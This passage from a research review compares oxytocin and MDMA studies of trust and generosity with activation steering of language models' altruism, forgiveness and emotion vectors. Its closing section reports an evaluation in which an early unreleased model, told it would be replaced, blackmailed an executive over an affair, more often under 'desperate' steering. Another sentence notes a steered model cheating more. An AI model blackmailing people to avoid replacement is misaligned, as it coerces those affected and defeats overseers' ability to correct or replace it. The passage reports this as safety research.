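- **Do the changes last?** Earp hopes that people will keep what they learn after a drug has worn off. Byrnes's theory implies that the brain will undo a change in desires unless rewards support it. In a language model the question mainly concerns fine-tuning, since steering is temporary.
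- **Are brains and language models alike enough?** If they are not, a drug that failed in people would tell a developer little about a vector, and a drug that succeeded would tell the developer no more. The plan to copy human social instincts depends even more heavily on the likeness, because the rewards would have to produce concern in a machine that had neither a human body nor a human childhood.

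## Oxytocin and trust: is there a dependable effect?

Oxytocin is a good test of whether a drug's effect on social behaviour is dependable, because several laboratories have studied it with nearly the same task, the trust game. Oxytocin researchers often invent a new task for each study, so when a result fails to replicate they can blame the difference in tasks. *Does Oxytocin Increase Trust in Humans?* (Nave, Camerer and McCullough, 2015) concentrated on the trust game because enough teams had used similar versions to allow a fair comparison.

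Two decades of these games suggest that an oxytocin nasal spray does not make people in general noticeably more trusting. It may make distrustful men send somewhat more money to strangers, but two studies from 2026 had conflicting results on this.

### The 2005 experiment

In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues gave 58 men a nasal spray of either 24 international units (IU) of oxytocin or a placebo. This dose is about 40 micrograms, close to the total amount of oxytocin in a human pituitary gland (Leng, Leng and Ludwig, 2022, *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*). Each man then played the investor in four trust games, each with a different partner, without learning what any partner sent back. The men on oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 out of 12 units, and the men on placebo sent 8.1.

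An investor might also send more because he has become more willing to take risks of any kind. Kosfeld and colleagues therefore had another 61 men play a similar game in which chance decided whether they got their money back. Oxytocin didn't change how much they invested, or how much receivers returned in the trust game. The drug seemed to make men more willing to rely on a stranger but no more generous.

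The paper became the most cited on oxytocin, but its evidence was weak. Psychologists often express the difference between two groups as Cohen's d, the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Here the difference was 1.5 units and the standard deviation about 3, so d was about 0.5. The p-value was 0.029 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase. Nave and colleagues calculated a two-sided 95% confidence interval for d of −0.02 to 1.03, so the data were barely compatible with no effect and also compatible with a very large one.

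Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 29 men in each group, the observed d has to reach about 0.44 to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true effect were 0.2, most experiments of this size would find no significant effect, and any that did find one would report more than twice the true effect. If journals published mainly the significant results, readers would see a consistent but badly inflated effect.

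### Six attempts to repeat it

By 2015, six teams, led by Baumgartner, Barraza, Mikolajczak, Klackl, Ebert and Yao, had given people oxytocin before a trust game. The table shows the averages that Nave and colleagues collected. A positive d means that people sent more money after oxytocin.

| Lead researcher | People compared | What the team changed | Sent after oxytocin | Sent after placebo | d |
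|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner (2008) | 49 | Brain scanning, and false news halfway through that half the partners had returned nothing | 7.75 of 12, then 8.36 | 7.64, then 6.47 | 0.23 |
| Barraza (2010) | 66 | The same partner four times, with the result after each round | 6.25 of 10 | 6.85 | −0.21 |
| Mikolajczak (2010) | 59 | Descriptions that made partners seem reliable or unreliable (figures for reliable partners) | 27.03 of 50 | 24.53 | 0.25 |
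| Klackl (2013) | 40 | Baumgartner's design without the scanner | 2.75 of 3.60, then 2.33 | 2.39, then 2.04 | 0.42 |
| Ebert (2013) | 13 | Photographs of partners, and both sprays for each person | 8.54 of 12 | 8.40 | 0.08 |
| Yao (2014) | 94 | Partners who had already played fairly or unfairly | 5.72 of 12 | 6.40 | −0.34 |

Several teams found that oxytocin affected trust, but rarely in the same way. In Baumgartner's experiment, the spray had almost no effect at first. After the men learned they had been betrayed, those on placebo sent less money and those on oxytocin did not. Klackl's team repeated the design and found no such pattern. Yao's team found that women, but not men, became less trusting after oxytocin.

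Mikolajczak's team reported that oxytocin led people to invest more with partners who seemed reliable, such as those who practised first aid, but not with partners who seemed unreliable, such as those who played violent sports. However, the effect was largest when the partner was a computer that responded at random. When Nave and colleagues used each person's investments with the computer to adjust for their attitude to risk, the effect on trust disappeared.

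Nave and colleagues then combined the original experiment with the six later ones, for a total of 481 people. The average effect was d = 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.28. They left out two conditions in which the original teams suspected that oxytocin would not help, and they made no correction for unpublished failures. Both choices favoured oxytocin. They calculated that even if the true effect were as large as 0.28, a study would need more than 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

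Oxytocin's effect on trust was no more dependable when trust was measured in other ways. In 2010 Mikolajczak and colleagues asked 60 people to write about their sexual habits and fantasies and hand in the answers in an envelope. Among those on placebo, 80% sealed and taped the envelope, compared with 7% of those on oxytocin. But the experimenter knew who had taken which and may have unintentionally influenced the participants. The same laboratory ran the test twice more with the experimenter blinded and found no effect. According to Discover Magazine's *More doubts over the oxytocin and trust theory*, the researchers said the two failures clearly ruled out a large effect on this task.

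That laboratory published its failures, but others have been more reluctant to contradict a famous paper. Leng and colleagues give the example of a study which claimed that oxytocin helps people read emotions from photographs of eyes. Its 30 participants scored about 27 out of 36 after oxytocin and 26 after placebo. Two later teams found no overall effect, but a reader who skimmed their abstracts would have counted both studies as support. One team's abstract highlighted a slight advantage for oxytocin in the first of two sessions, and the other team drew attention to a correlation with one of three empathy scales.

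### A registered trial with 677 men

Participants in the 2005 experiment had met briefly beforehand, but those in the failed replications had not, so perhaps oxytocin needed that contact to work. Declerck, Boone and colleagues (2020), in *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, tested this idea on 677 men in Antwerp and Magdeburg. The team included Fehr, and the journal accepted their hypotheses and planned analysis before the experiment began. Half the men received 24 IU of oxytocin and half received saline. Of the 677 men, 351 stayed in private cubicles and played anonymously, while the other 326 first sat at a table in groups of eight.

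The amount of contact between participants was adjusted after piloting. In one pilot session, strangers who shook hands and introduced themselves went on to send an average of 10.9 of their 12 units, which left oxytocin little room to raise the figure. Men who sat together in silence found it awkward and sent 7.5. In the final version, the men filled in questionnaires at the table and could talk if they wished.

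Oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. They sent about 0.1 units less after oxytocin than after placebo. The anonymous men sent about 0.5 units more, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.27 to 1.31. The data were 10 to 20 times more likely if oxytocin had no effect than if it had one, depending on how large an effect the researchers thought likely beforehand. Blinding worked well. Among the men who guessed what they had taken, 28% of those on oxytocin and 33% of those on placebo thought it was a hormone.

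*Oxytocin and Trust*, an essay by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, reported that men who had sat together felt less connected than those who had never met. Oxytocin may have amplified unfriendly cues from the meeting instead of friendly ones, but the researchers thought of this explanation only after seeing the results.

One result suggested that oxytocin might increase trust among less trusting men. Two weeks earlier, the men had answered a questionnaire about how much they generally trusted others. Among those who scored below the median and played anonymously, men on placebo sent about 7.0 units and men on oxytocin sent 1.3 more, an increase of 19% (p = 0.039). The team had also looked for differences by risk attitude, selfishness, sociability, autistic traits and blocked noses, so one p-value just under 0.05 was weak evidence. Declerck and colleagues called the analysis exploratory and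 asked for a new test.

### Two answers in 2026

Two teams ran that test and reached different conclusions. Kroll and colleagues (2026), in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*, gave oxytocin or placebo to 211 people. They found no increase in trust, and no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were beforehand or how sensitive they were to reward and punishment. They then combined their data with data from 321 people in Declerck and colleagues' trial, 532 in total, and again found no increase.

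*Revisiting non-significant effects of intranasal oxytocin using equivalence tests* examined 34 non-significant results that one laboratory had left unpublished, to test whether any effect was too small to matter. An ordinary significance test cannot show this, because a small study may miss a real effect. For about three quarters of the results, the data were too imprecise to show whether an effect was absent.

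In equivalence testing, the researcher first chooses the smallest effect worth knowing about. Kroll and colleagues chose a d of 0.33 in either direction. The researcher then calculates a 90% confidence interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each limit. If the whole interval lies between −0.33 and 0.33, the researcher concludes that any effect is smaller than the chosen size.

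Suppose a trial found a d of 0.12. With 211 people, the interval would run from about −0.11 to 0.35. That includes both zero and effects above the limit of 0.33, so the trial would be inconclusive. With 532 people, the same d would give an interval from about −0.02 to 0.26, and the researcher could rule out an effect as large as 0.33. In the actual tests, Kroll and colleagues' own data were likewise inconclusive, and the pooled data met the standard for equivalence.

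The limits of 0.33 were wide enough to dismiss most effects ever attributed to the spray. An anonymous reviewer, whose comments appear with Espinosa (2023), *Does oxytocin enhance pro-social behaviors?*, pointed out that the typical effect in meta-analyses of oxytocin is only about 0.14. In a letter about their plan, *Oxytocin, individual differences, and trust game behavior* (2023), Kroll's team replied that they wanted to know whether ordinary laboratories, which often test 20 to 50 people per group, should keep looking, and did not mean to show that oxytocin does nothing. Ruling out a d of 0.1 would take about 2,500 people.

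Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) tested the exploratory result directly in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, which *PNAS* published in August 2026. They registered the hypothesis in advance, used a questionnaire to select 359 low-trusting men, and kept the game strictly anonymous. Each player had 12 euros, and the investor could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them (AlphaGalileo, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*). Men on oxytocin sent about 15% more than men on placebo. When the researchers added 219 low-trusting people from an earlier study, for a total of 578, the increase was 16.9%.

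### Can both results be right?

The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. The low-trusting men in Declerck and colleagues' anonymous condition sent about 7 units on placebo, with a standard deviation of about 4, judging by the width of the confidence intervals. If Vogt's men were similar, a 15% increase is about one euro, or an effect size (d) of roughly 0.26. That is smaller than 0.33, the smallest effect Kroll and colleagues considered worth pursuing. If only half of all men responded, the average effect across all men would be about 0.13.

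Kroll and colleagues found no evidence that oxytocin's effect depends on baseline trust, which is harder to reconcile with Vogt and colleagues' result. However, a study needs many more people to compare effects between two groups than to detect an overall effect. Kroll's team calculated beforehand that about 220 people would be enough only if the effect differed greatly between trusting and distrustful people. Their result is therefore evidence against a large difference, but only weak evidence against a modest one.

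Another difference is that Kroll and colleagues planned to let participants meet before the game, as Kosfeld's had, whereas Vogt and colleagues kept them apart. In the 2020 trial, oxytocin raised investments among low-trusting men who were anonymous but, if anything, lowered them among low-trusting men who had met. Whether participants had met could therefore explain the whole disagreement. If it does, Vogt and colleagues' result does not support the 2005 finding, because Kosfeld's men had met and were not selected for low trust.

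The 321 people Kroll added to the pooled analysis probably came from the contact condition of Declerck and colleagues' 2020 trial, since that condition had 326 people and matches Kroll's design. Vogt's 219 probably came from the anonymous condition, since the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes the earlier study as comparable and says it had already pointed to the effect. If both inferences are correct, each team pooled its results with the half of the 2020 trial that agreed with it. Vogt's pooled figure would also include the data that suggested the hypothesis, so the 15% from the new sample is the better estimate.

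In the 2020 trial, the estimated effect grew steadily as men's trust scores fell, but in the new study, Vogt and colleagues found that the most distrustful of their low-trusting men responded no more than the rest. Perhaps everyone below some level of trust responds alike, or perhaps the questionnaire picks out some other trait that matters more.

Vogt and colleagues have the stronger evidence on distrustful men, because they predicted the effect and recruited enough of these men to test it. But Fehr also worked on the 2005 and 2020 studies, and no independent laboratory has confirmed the result yet. A trial that randomly assigned distrustful men either to meet their partners or to remain anonymous would show whether contact matters. It should also include women, because the 2020 trial and Vogt's tested only men.

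Even if oxytocin were confirmed to increase trust, that would not show that it makes anyone care more about other people. Fehr suggests that the drug may make people more likely to expect cooperation, or less afraid of being cheated. Both concern what the investor expects to happen to his own money.

### Does the spray reach the brain?

A null result in these trials is evidence about the spray, and only indirect evidence about oxytocin in the brain. The blood–brain barrier keeps most large molecules out of the brain, and researchers have assumed that oxytocin bypasses it when sprayed into the nose. Most of them relied on a single experiment from 2002, which used a different hormone, vasopressin. Nave and colleagues found only one human experiment that measured oxytocin in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord after a spray, with three people treated and one control. Oxytocin in the fluid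 had not risen after 45 minutes, about when most teams begin their tasks, but it had after 75. Studies of macaques gave mixed results.

Leng and colleagues recount how researchers once gave people vasopressin through the nose to improve memory. Early studies looked promising, but larger ones failed. Only tiny amounts entered the brain, and vasopressin in the body raised blood pressure and alertness enough to distort the results of memory tests. Oxytocin spray can also act on the body, because it raises the hormone's level in the blood far above normal and many organs have receptors for it. In one comparison, oxytocin reduced activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, whether it was sprayed into the nose or injected into a vein. Some changes in the brain may therefore be responses to the hormone's effects on the rest of the body.

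Blood tests haven't settled whether oxytocin affects trust. One study of 1,158 people found the most trust among those with very high or very low oxytocin, but its researchers skipped a step that removes other substances from the sample. Nave and colleagues say that without this step, the readings were 10 to 100 times too high.

Small studies in prominent journals had similarly linked testosterone to changes in economic behaviour. A trial published in 2025 gave men a single dose through the nose, with 10 to 20 times as many participants as most earlier trials. It found no convincing effect on any of its main measures, which included aversion to risk and to losses, and gave strong evidence against effects larger than a d of about 0.15 to 0.26, depending on the measure. The trial did not exactly replicate any earlier experiment, so a defender of an earlier finding could still point to some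 difference in method, the same defence that sustained the oxytocin claim for fifteen years.

### How reliable is steering?

In activation steering, researchers can read the activations to confirm that the vector was delivered, but its effect on behaviour can still be erratic. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors for dozens of behaviours and measured the effect on each prompt. For some behaviours, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on nearly half the prompts, even when the average effect was in the right direction. Some vectors also encoded irrelevant patterns, such as a preference for the answer labelled A.

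In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of unreliable steering. They built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types worked on average and none was clearly best, but each often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. Steering worked better when the differences between the paired examples used to build a vector pointed in similar directions.

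For example, suppose a model has only two activations, and subtracting their values for the selfish answer from those for the generous answer gives (3, 0) for one pair of prompts and (−2, 1) for another. The steering vector is the average of these differences, (0.5, 0.5). Its dot product with the first difference is 3 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.5, so adding the vector moves the model towards generosity on that pair. Its dot product with the second is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = −0.5, so adding it there moves the model slightly towards selfishness. If "generosity" covers several different things inside a model, an average may represent none of them well.

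A vector can also work but do much worse than a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of getting a model to work a given concept into its answers. A judge model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of them made the total zero. On Google's small Gemma 2 models, asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average. Vectors made from average differences scored about 0.24, and sparse autoencoder features scored about 0.17.

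Later work narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that researchers had been choosing the wrong features. Some features respond to a concept in the text a model reads but have little influence on what it writes. Discarding these made steering two to three times as effective. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained vectors directly for their effect on the output and came closer to prompting. Their vectors also withstood user tricks that defeated a written instruction, which is a good reason to use vectors.

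A method that works in one model may not work in another. In *Steering off Course* (2025), Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three published methods on as many as 36 models from 14 families. The original papers had tested only a few models. Many of the others did not improve, and some got worse. The methods targeted factual accuracy and simple tasks, so these results are indirect evidence about generosity. *AxBench* is also indirect evidence, because most of its concepts are things a text might mention rather than ways of treating people.

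More recent teams have applied some of these lessons. In a 2026 study of generosity, Zhang and colleagues kept only features that pointed the same way across nine wordings of the prompt. Ong and colleagues look for a usable range of strengths before comparing vectors, since a strength that barely affects one model may make another produce gibberish. A developer who wants a dependably generous model would still need to test the vector on prompts that weren't used to build it.

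### What changes when trials are cheap

Steering experiments need not have the low statistical power that was a problem in oxytocin research for years. Recruiting 677 men and giving them a nasal spray took two universities and a great deal of organisation, but a researcher can collect 10,000 answers from a small language model in an afternoon. The researcher can also run exactly the same prompt with and without the steering vector, whereas a man can play his first trust game only once, either with oxytocin or without it.

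When trials are quick to run, it is easier to find effects that aren't there. If a team tries 32 layers, 10 strengths and 5 wordings, it has 1,600 combinations, and about 80 would pass a 5% test even if the vector did nothing. To guard against this, the team could write down its choice in advance, as Vogt and colleagues did, or pick the best combination on one set of prompts and report the result on another, which takes almost no extra work.

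Very large samples also make trivial effects statistically significant. With 10,000 answers in each condition, a d of 0.03 would pass a two-sided test at the 5% level. Developers therefore need to decide beforehand how large a change would matter, as Kroll and colleagues did, and justify the figure. They should also report how often the vector has the wrong effect. If steering raises the gift by 20 points on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 10 on the rest, the average rises by 8, and a developer who saw only the average would not know that the model gave less on 40% of prompts.

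A test of a steering vector also needs something like a placebo. Adding any large vector disturbs a model, so researchers can add a random one of the same length to see how much of the change comes from the disturbance alone. They can also compare the steering vector with a plain written instruction, which *AxBench* shows can be hard to beat.

A researcher who collects ten thousand answers from one model learns a great deal about that model but very little about others. To claim that a generosity vector works in language models generally, the researcher has to build and test it in many of them, including the large commercial systems whose activations outsiders usually can't access.

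## MDMA: do warmer feelings bring kinder conduct?

MDMA is a better drug than oxytocin for testing whether warmer feelings lead to kinder conduct. Most people can't tell an oxytocin spray from salt water, but people who take MDMA usually feel it strongly, and many describe warmth towards the people around them. In the laboratory, MDMA reliably makes people feel closer to others and usually makes them respond more to other people's emotions. It changes what they do with money much less reliably, and a trial that used several economic games found no change in any of them.

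Experiments on language models have also found that tone and conduct don't always change together. Steering made one model sound much more forgiving but make less forgiving choices, and it made another cheat more while its tone stayed composed.

### How MDMA acts

Nerve cells normally take back some of the serotonin they release through a protein called the serotonin transporter. MDMA binds to this transporter, makes the cell release much more serotonin and hinders its removal. Cocaine, amphetamine and methamphetamine act mainly on the transporters for dopamine and norepinephrine, according to Cid-Jofré, Bahamondes and colleagues (2024), in *Psychostimulants and social behaviors*. This could explain why MDMA is known for warmth and the others for energy. Niazi describes a 2024 experiment that traced MDMA's effect on empathy-like behaviour to serotonin in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved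 in reward. Putting the drug directly into that region was enough to produce the effect.

Researchers disagree about whether oxytocin also plays a part. MDMA raises blood levels of oxytocin. *Examining associations between MDMA/ecstasy and classic psychedelic use and impairments* (Jones, Lipson and Wang, 2023) cites a trial in which people's prosocial feelings correlated more closely with their blood levels of oxytocin than with those of MDMA.

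Kuypers, de la Torre and colleagues (2014) tested whether MDMA increases empathy by releasing oxytocin. Twenty people who had used MDMA before each received four treatments on separate days: 75 mg of MDMA, the same dose with pindolol (a drug that partly blocks one type of serotonin receptor), an oxytocin spray, and placebos only. If MDMA worked by releasing oxytocin, the spray should have had a similar effect. MDMA increased emotional empathy, with or without pindolol, but the spray did not. Changes in blood oxytocin also did not predict changes in empathy.

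Genetic evidence also supports this. *Oxytocin receptor gene variations and socio-emotional effects of MDMA* (Vizeli and Liechti, 2018) found that none of the gene variants it examined altered MDMA's effect on empathy.

These results don't rule out a role for oxytocin released inside the brain. The spray may not have reached the brain, and blood levels are a poor guide to brain levels. In anaesthetised rats, MDMA strengthened connections in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that researchers link to empathy, but blocking the oxytocin receptors there first prevented this. Pindolol also leaves more than half of its target receptors free, so Kuypers's trial can't rule out a role for those receptors either.

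### Closeness and empathy

The evidence is strongest for what people say they feel. *Does ±3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (ecstasy) induce subjective feelings of social connection in humans?* combined 27 placebo-controlled studies, with 592 participants in total, of whether people felt sociable, loving, friendly and so on. Jones and colleagues found an average effect (d) of 0.86. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average person on MDMA feels more sociable than about 80% of people on placebo. No estimate of oxytocin's effect on trust is nearly that large.

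In Peled-Avron and colleagues' meta-analysis, MDMA also increased scores on tests of emotional empathy, but not cognitive empathy. In one of the main studies, *MDMA enhances emotional empathy and prosocial behavior* (2013), Hysek, Schmid and colleagues gave 16 women and 16 men 125 mg of MDMA on one day and placebo on another. After taking MDMA, volunteers reported more concern for the people in the Multifaceted Empathy Test's photographs and more arousal at seeing them.

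In Vizeli and Liechti's pooled data, people on MDMA reported more concern for people showing positive emotions but were worse at recognising fearful, sad and angry faces. People who need help seldom look happy, and someone on MDMA might miss their distress, so more emotional empathy of this kind would not necessarily lead to more help.

### Trials that found kinder choices

Hysek and colleagues also measured social value orientation by asking volunteers to choose between ways of dividing money with another person. The researchers then converted the choices into an angle. Someone who only maximises their own payoff scores about 0 degrees, and someone who gives the other person's payoff equal weight scores about 45. MDMA increased the scores, though its effects on prosociality and empathy differed between men and women.

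The result looks weaker in the larger pool. Vizeli and Liechti found only a trend towards a higher angle (p = 0.08). The pool probably includes the original study's volunteers, because Liechti had worked on that study too. The two researchers also found that people who were already prosocial leaned towards the split with the largest total on placebo, but more towards equal shares on MDMA. It's hard to say that this different idea of fairness is kinder.

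The other well-known positive result comes from Anthony Gabay and colleagues, who had men play a repeated prisoner's dilemma after taking MDMA or a placebo. Society for Neuroscience's *Ecstasy Ingredient May Promote Cooperation* (2018) reports that men on MDMA were more likely to cooperate with an opponent who had betrayed them but was otherwise trustworthy. They were no more likely to cooperate with untrustworthy opponents, so the drug did not simply make them gullible.

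But even a selfish player has good reason to forgive a usually cooperative partner who defects once, if he expects that partner to cooperate again. Retaliating may start a run of mutual defection, while letting the defection pass can soon restore the higher payoffs of cooperation. The men on MDMA may have cared more about their partners or been more optimistic about what they would do.

### Borissova's trial

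Borissova and colleagues ran a broader test with 18 men and seven women who had all used MDMA before, typically about ten times. Two hours after taking 100 mg of MDMA, they reported feeling far more euphoric than after placebo, and closer to others. They also rated their own empathy and compassion higher, but these increases were not significant at the team's corrected threshold. They did not report trusting others more.

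MDMA produced no significant change in any of the economic games. The table gives the average amounts out of £5. The last column shows the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if MDMA has no effect than if it has one. Borissova and colleagues counted anything above 3 as evidence of no effect.

| Decision | After placebo | After MDMA | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the public goods game | 4.81 | 4.73 | 4.9 |
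| Gift in the dictator game | 2.77 | 2.82 | 6.0 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game | 3.12 | 3.48 | 3.3 |
| Lowest offer accepted in the ultimatum game | 1.72 | 1.74 | 5.9 |

The results of the trust task were less clear. The total that people invested in the 20 entrepreneurs did not differ significantly between the two days, but the Bayes factor favoured neither an effect nor its absence, and the result depended on whether people had taken MDMA on the first day or the second. MDMA did not make photographed faces look more trustworthy. In the trial's own new test of emotional empathy, it did not change how good or bad people felt after hearing happy, sad and angry stories.

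People on MDMA felt closer to others, but that same afternoon they gave away almost exactly as much as they did on placebo. This is a good reason to doubt that warmth automatically leads to generosity, but several features of the trial limit what it can rule out.

In the public goods game, people had little room to become more generous on MDMA, because they already contributed 96% of their money on placebo. The dictator game is better evidence, although even there people on placebo gave away more than half.

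The trial could also have missed a modest effect. With 22 people, each compared with themselves, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the average change was at least about 0.6 of the standard deviation of the changes. Detecting an effect half that size as reliably would take about 90 people. The 95% confidence interval for the dictator game ran from a fall of 34p to a rise of 50p, so MDMA could still have increased gifts by nearly a fifth. For ultimatum offers, the interval extended to a rise of £1.07, about a third. The Bayes factors don't remove this uncertainty, because they were calculated on the assumption that any real effect would be fairly large.

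The dose might also have been too low. Kuypers's volunteers took 75 mg. Their emotional empathy rose, but they were no more trusting or trustworthy over 90 rounds of a simplified trust game. Borissova and colleagues mention another trial at 75 mg that found no change in volunteers' social value orientation. Hysek's volunteers took 125 mg, and theirs did change. Perhaps feelings respond to a smaller dose than conduct does. Borissova and colleagues point out that therapists often use higher doses than theirs and top them up during the session. But the trials also used different tasks, and nobody has tested several doses on the same games with enough people to tell whether dose explains the different results.

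Timing is a less convincing explanation. Participants did the tasks two to four hours after taking the capsule, partly after the peak of the experience, but blood levels of MDMA were almost the same at four hours as at two.

The games may have been too impersonal, since each person made a single decision on paper or a screen and learned nothing about how the other player responded. Gabay's men, by contrast, played many rounds and saw the results. In an earlier study, people who took their own ecstasy at home were more generous in the dictator and ultimatum games, but they knew what they had taken and may have behaved as they thought ecstasy users should.

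### Would another drug do the same?

If MDMA's warmth comes from its special effect on serotonin, an ordinary stimulant should not produce it. Molla, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Drug-induced social connection*. Volunteers made small talk with a stranger of the same sex for 45 minutes, answering questions such as "What is your favorite holiday?". In one study, 18 people did this once after 100 mg of MDMA and once after placebo, with a different partner each time. In the other, 19 people did the same with 20 mg of methamphetamine in place of MDMA.

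Both MDMA and methamphetamine increased feelings of connection, though the researchers had expected only MDMA to do so. On a scale up to 9, liking for the partner rose from 6.2 to 8.1 with MDMA and from 6.7 to 8.1 with methamphetamine. Ratings of closeness rose by about the same amount in both studies, from 4.9 to 6.4 with MDMA and from 5.1 to 6.7 with methamphetamine, but only the increase with methamphetamine was statistically significant. After either drug, people also found the conversation more meaningful and more often felt that their partner cared about them.

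Molla and colleagues suggest that people may feel connected because they talk more, whatever drug makes them talkative. Their laboratory had earlier found that discussing personal topics without drugs produced a similar increase in connection. MDMA made people feel more trusting, grateful and loved, while methamphetamine did not. But the two studies used separate groups and one dose of each drug, so they can't show which drug has the stronger effect. Neither study tested whether people would give up anything for their partner.

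In *The entactogen MDMA (3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine, “Ecstasy”) disrupts helping behaviour*, Sáez-Briones, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) did measure help, in rats. They put one rat in a chamber with 5 cm of water, which rats dislike, and another in a dry chamber next to it. The dry rat could let the wet one out by pushing a door. Over 12 daily sessions, more and more of the untreated helpers did so, and they got faster at it. They were slower when the wet rat was absent or replaced with a stuffed toy.

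The team repeated this with 67 pairs, giving some helpers MDMA half an hour before each session. Helpers on 5 or 10 mg per kilogram of body weight no longer opened the door within the five minutes allowed. At 0.5 and 1 mg, MDMA reduced help only after the pairs swapped roles, when the helpers were rats that had been in the water themselves. At 0.25 mg it had no effect.

MDMA could have interfered with helping without making the rats callous. Rats have to learn to open the door, and MDMA can impair learning. It can also change anxiety, and each helper received the drug 12 days in a row, whereas the human volunteers took it once. The researchers saw no sign that the helpers were too restless to manage the door, and they think the drug may have disrupted the skills needed to help while leaving the willingness intact. The rat and human doses are also hard to compare. A 100 mg dose is about 1.4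 mg per kilogram for a 70 kg person, but rats usually need more of a drug per kilogram than people do.

Still, inferring the rats' behaviour from their brains would have given the wrong answer. At 10 mg per kilogram, MDMA strengthened the changes in brain connections that theories of empathy associate with prosocial behaviour, partly through oxytocin, yet the helpers left their companions in the water.

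### Altruism and forgiveness vectors

Tone and choices are much easier to compare in a steered language model, because the model gives an amount and a justification in the same answer. Sun and Zhang made this comparison with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. They added their altruism vector at layer 20 of 28 while the model played six games, including the dictator, trust and ultimatum games. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how altruistic each answer was and extracted the decision.

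In the dictator game, the model gave away an average of $15 of its $100 without steering and as much as $55 at a steering strength of 3. Its reasons changed as well. It used the word "utility" 1.5 times per answer at a strength of −3 and hardly at all at 3. The word "kind" was almost absent without steering but appeared about once per answer at 3. Unlike in Borissova's trial, warmer language came with larger gifts.

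The model's ratings and behaviour did not always change by the same amount. In the apology game, the model has caused another player to lose $100 and decides how much compensation to pay. Between strengths of 0 and 5, its altruism ratings tripled while its payments rose by only half. The comparison is loose, because a rating out of 100 need not rise in proportion to a sum of money, and the model's answers were becoming less coherent at a strength of 5.

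The forgiveness vector provides stronger evidence, because the ratings and the choices sometimes moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built it from answers that favoured second chances over grudges, and tested it in eight situations. In one, a partner had kept everything the model sent in an earlier trust game. As the steering strength increased, GPT-4.1-mini rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. The steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and proposed sending around $30 as a cautious sign of trust. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathise with the partner's difficulties and to mention the profit it might make. Steering also made its choices less forgiving in games about costly punishment and choosing a partner.

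A developer who wanted the model to give partners a real second chance, and who checked only how its answers sounded, would have wrongly concluded that stronger steering was working better. The steered model's behavior could still be defended as forgiving, since a person who has been cheated can forgive the cheat and still risk only $30. The vector may have captured how people talk about forgiveness, which includes a lot of advice about caution.

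Steering away from altruism was less effective. The model became slightly more selfish down to a strength of −2, but beyond that its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one line in the model. If so, subtracting an altruism vector is a poor way to learn how a selfish model would behave.

They also built a separate vector for how altruistic the model expects other players to be. This vector changed the model's predictions of another player's gift more than the altruism vector did. The two vectors overlap, but a researcher can partly separate generosity from optimism about others by steering with one at a time, which Gabay's team could not do with MDMA.

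All of these results come from one small model, and the same judge rated the tone and recorded the decisions. Dollar amounts are easy to check, so the judge's biases matter more for the tone ratings.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Altruism vectors target conduct fairly directly, since Sun and Zhang built theirs from answers about whether to help. A closer parallel to MDMA would be to change something like an emotion and see whether conduct changes. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported such an experiment on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns inside the model that influence its behaviour somewhat as emotions influence people's, and they say these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

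Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "loving". Claude wrote 1,200 short stories for each word, each about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th word or fragment onwards, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They calculated each emotion's vector by subtracting the average for all the emotions from the average for that one. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, because these had nothing to do with emotion.

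The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to have taken the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose towards a dangerous level, although only the number had changed.

The emotion vectors also affected the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used in chess. They then steered with an emotion vector while the model read some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if two activities started with equal scores and only one was steered, the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% of the time with "hostile".

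The more serious tests concerned misconduct. In one, the model played an email assistant that learned from a company's messages that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic's article of the same title reports that an early, unreleased version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" increased the rate, and steering with "calm" reduced it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail.

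Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, so reducing an unpleasant emotion can make a model behave worse.

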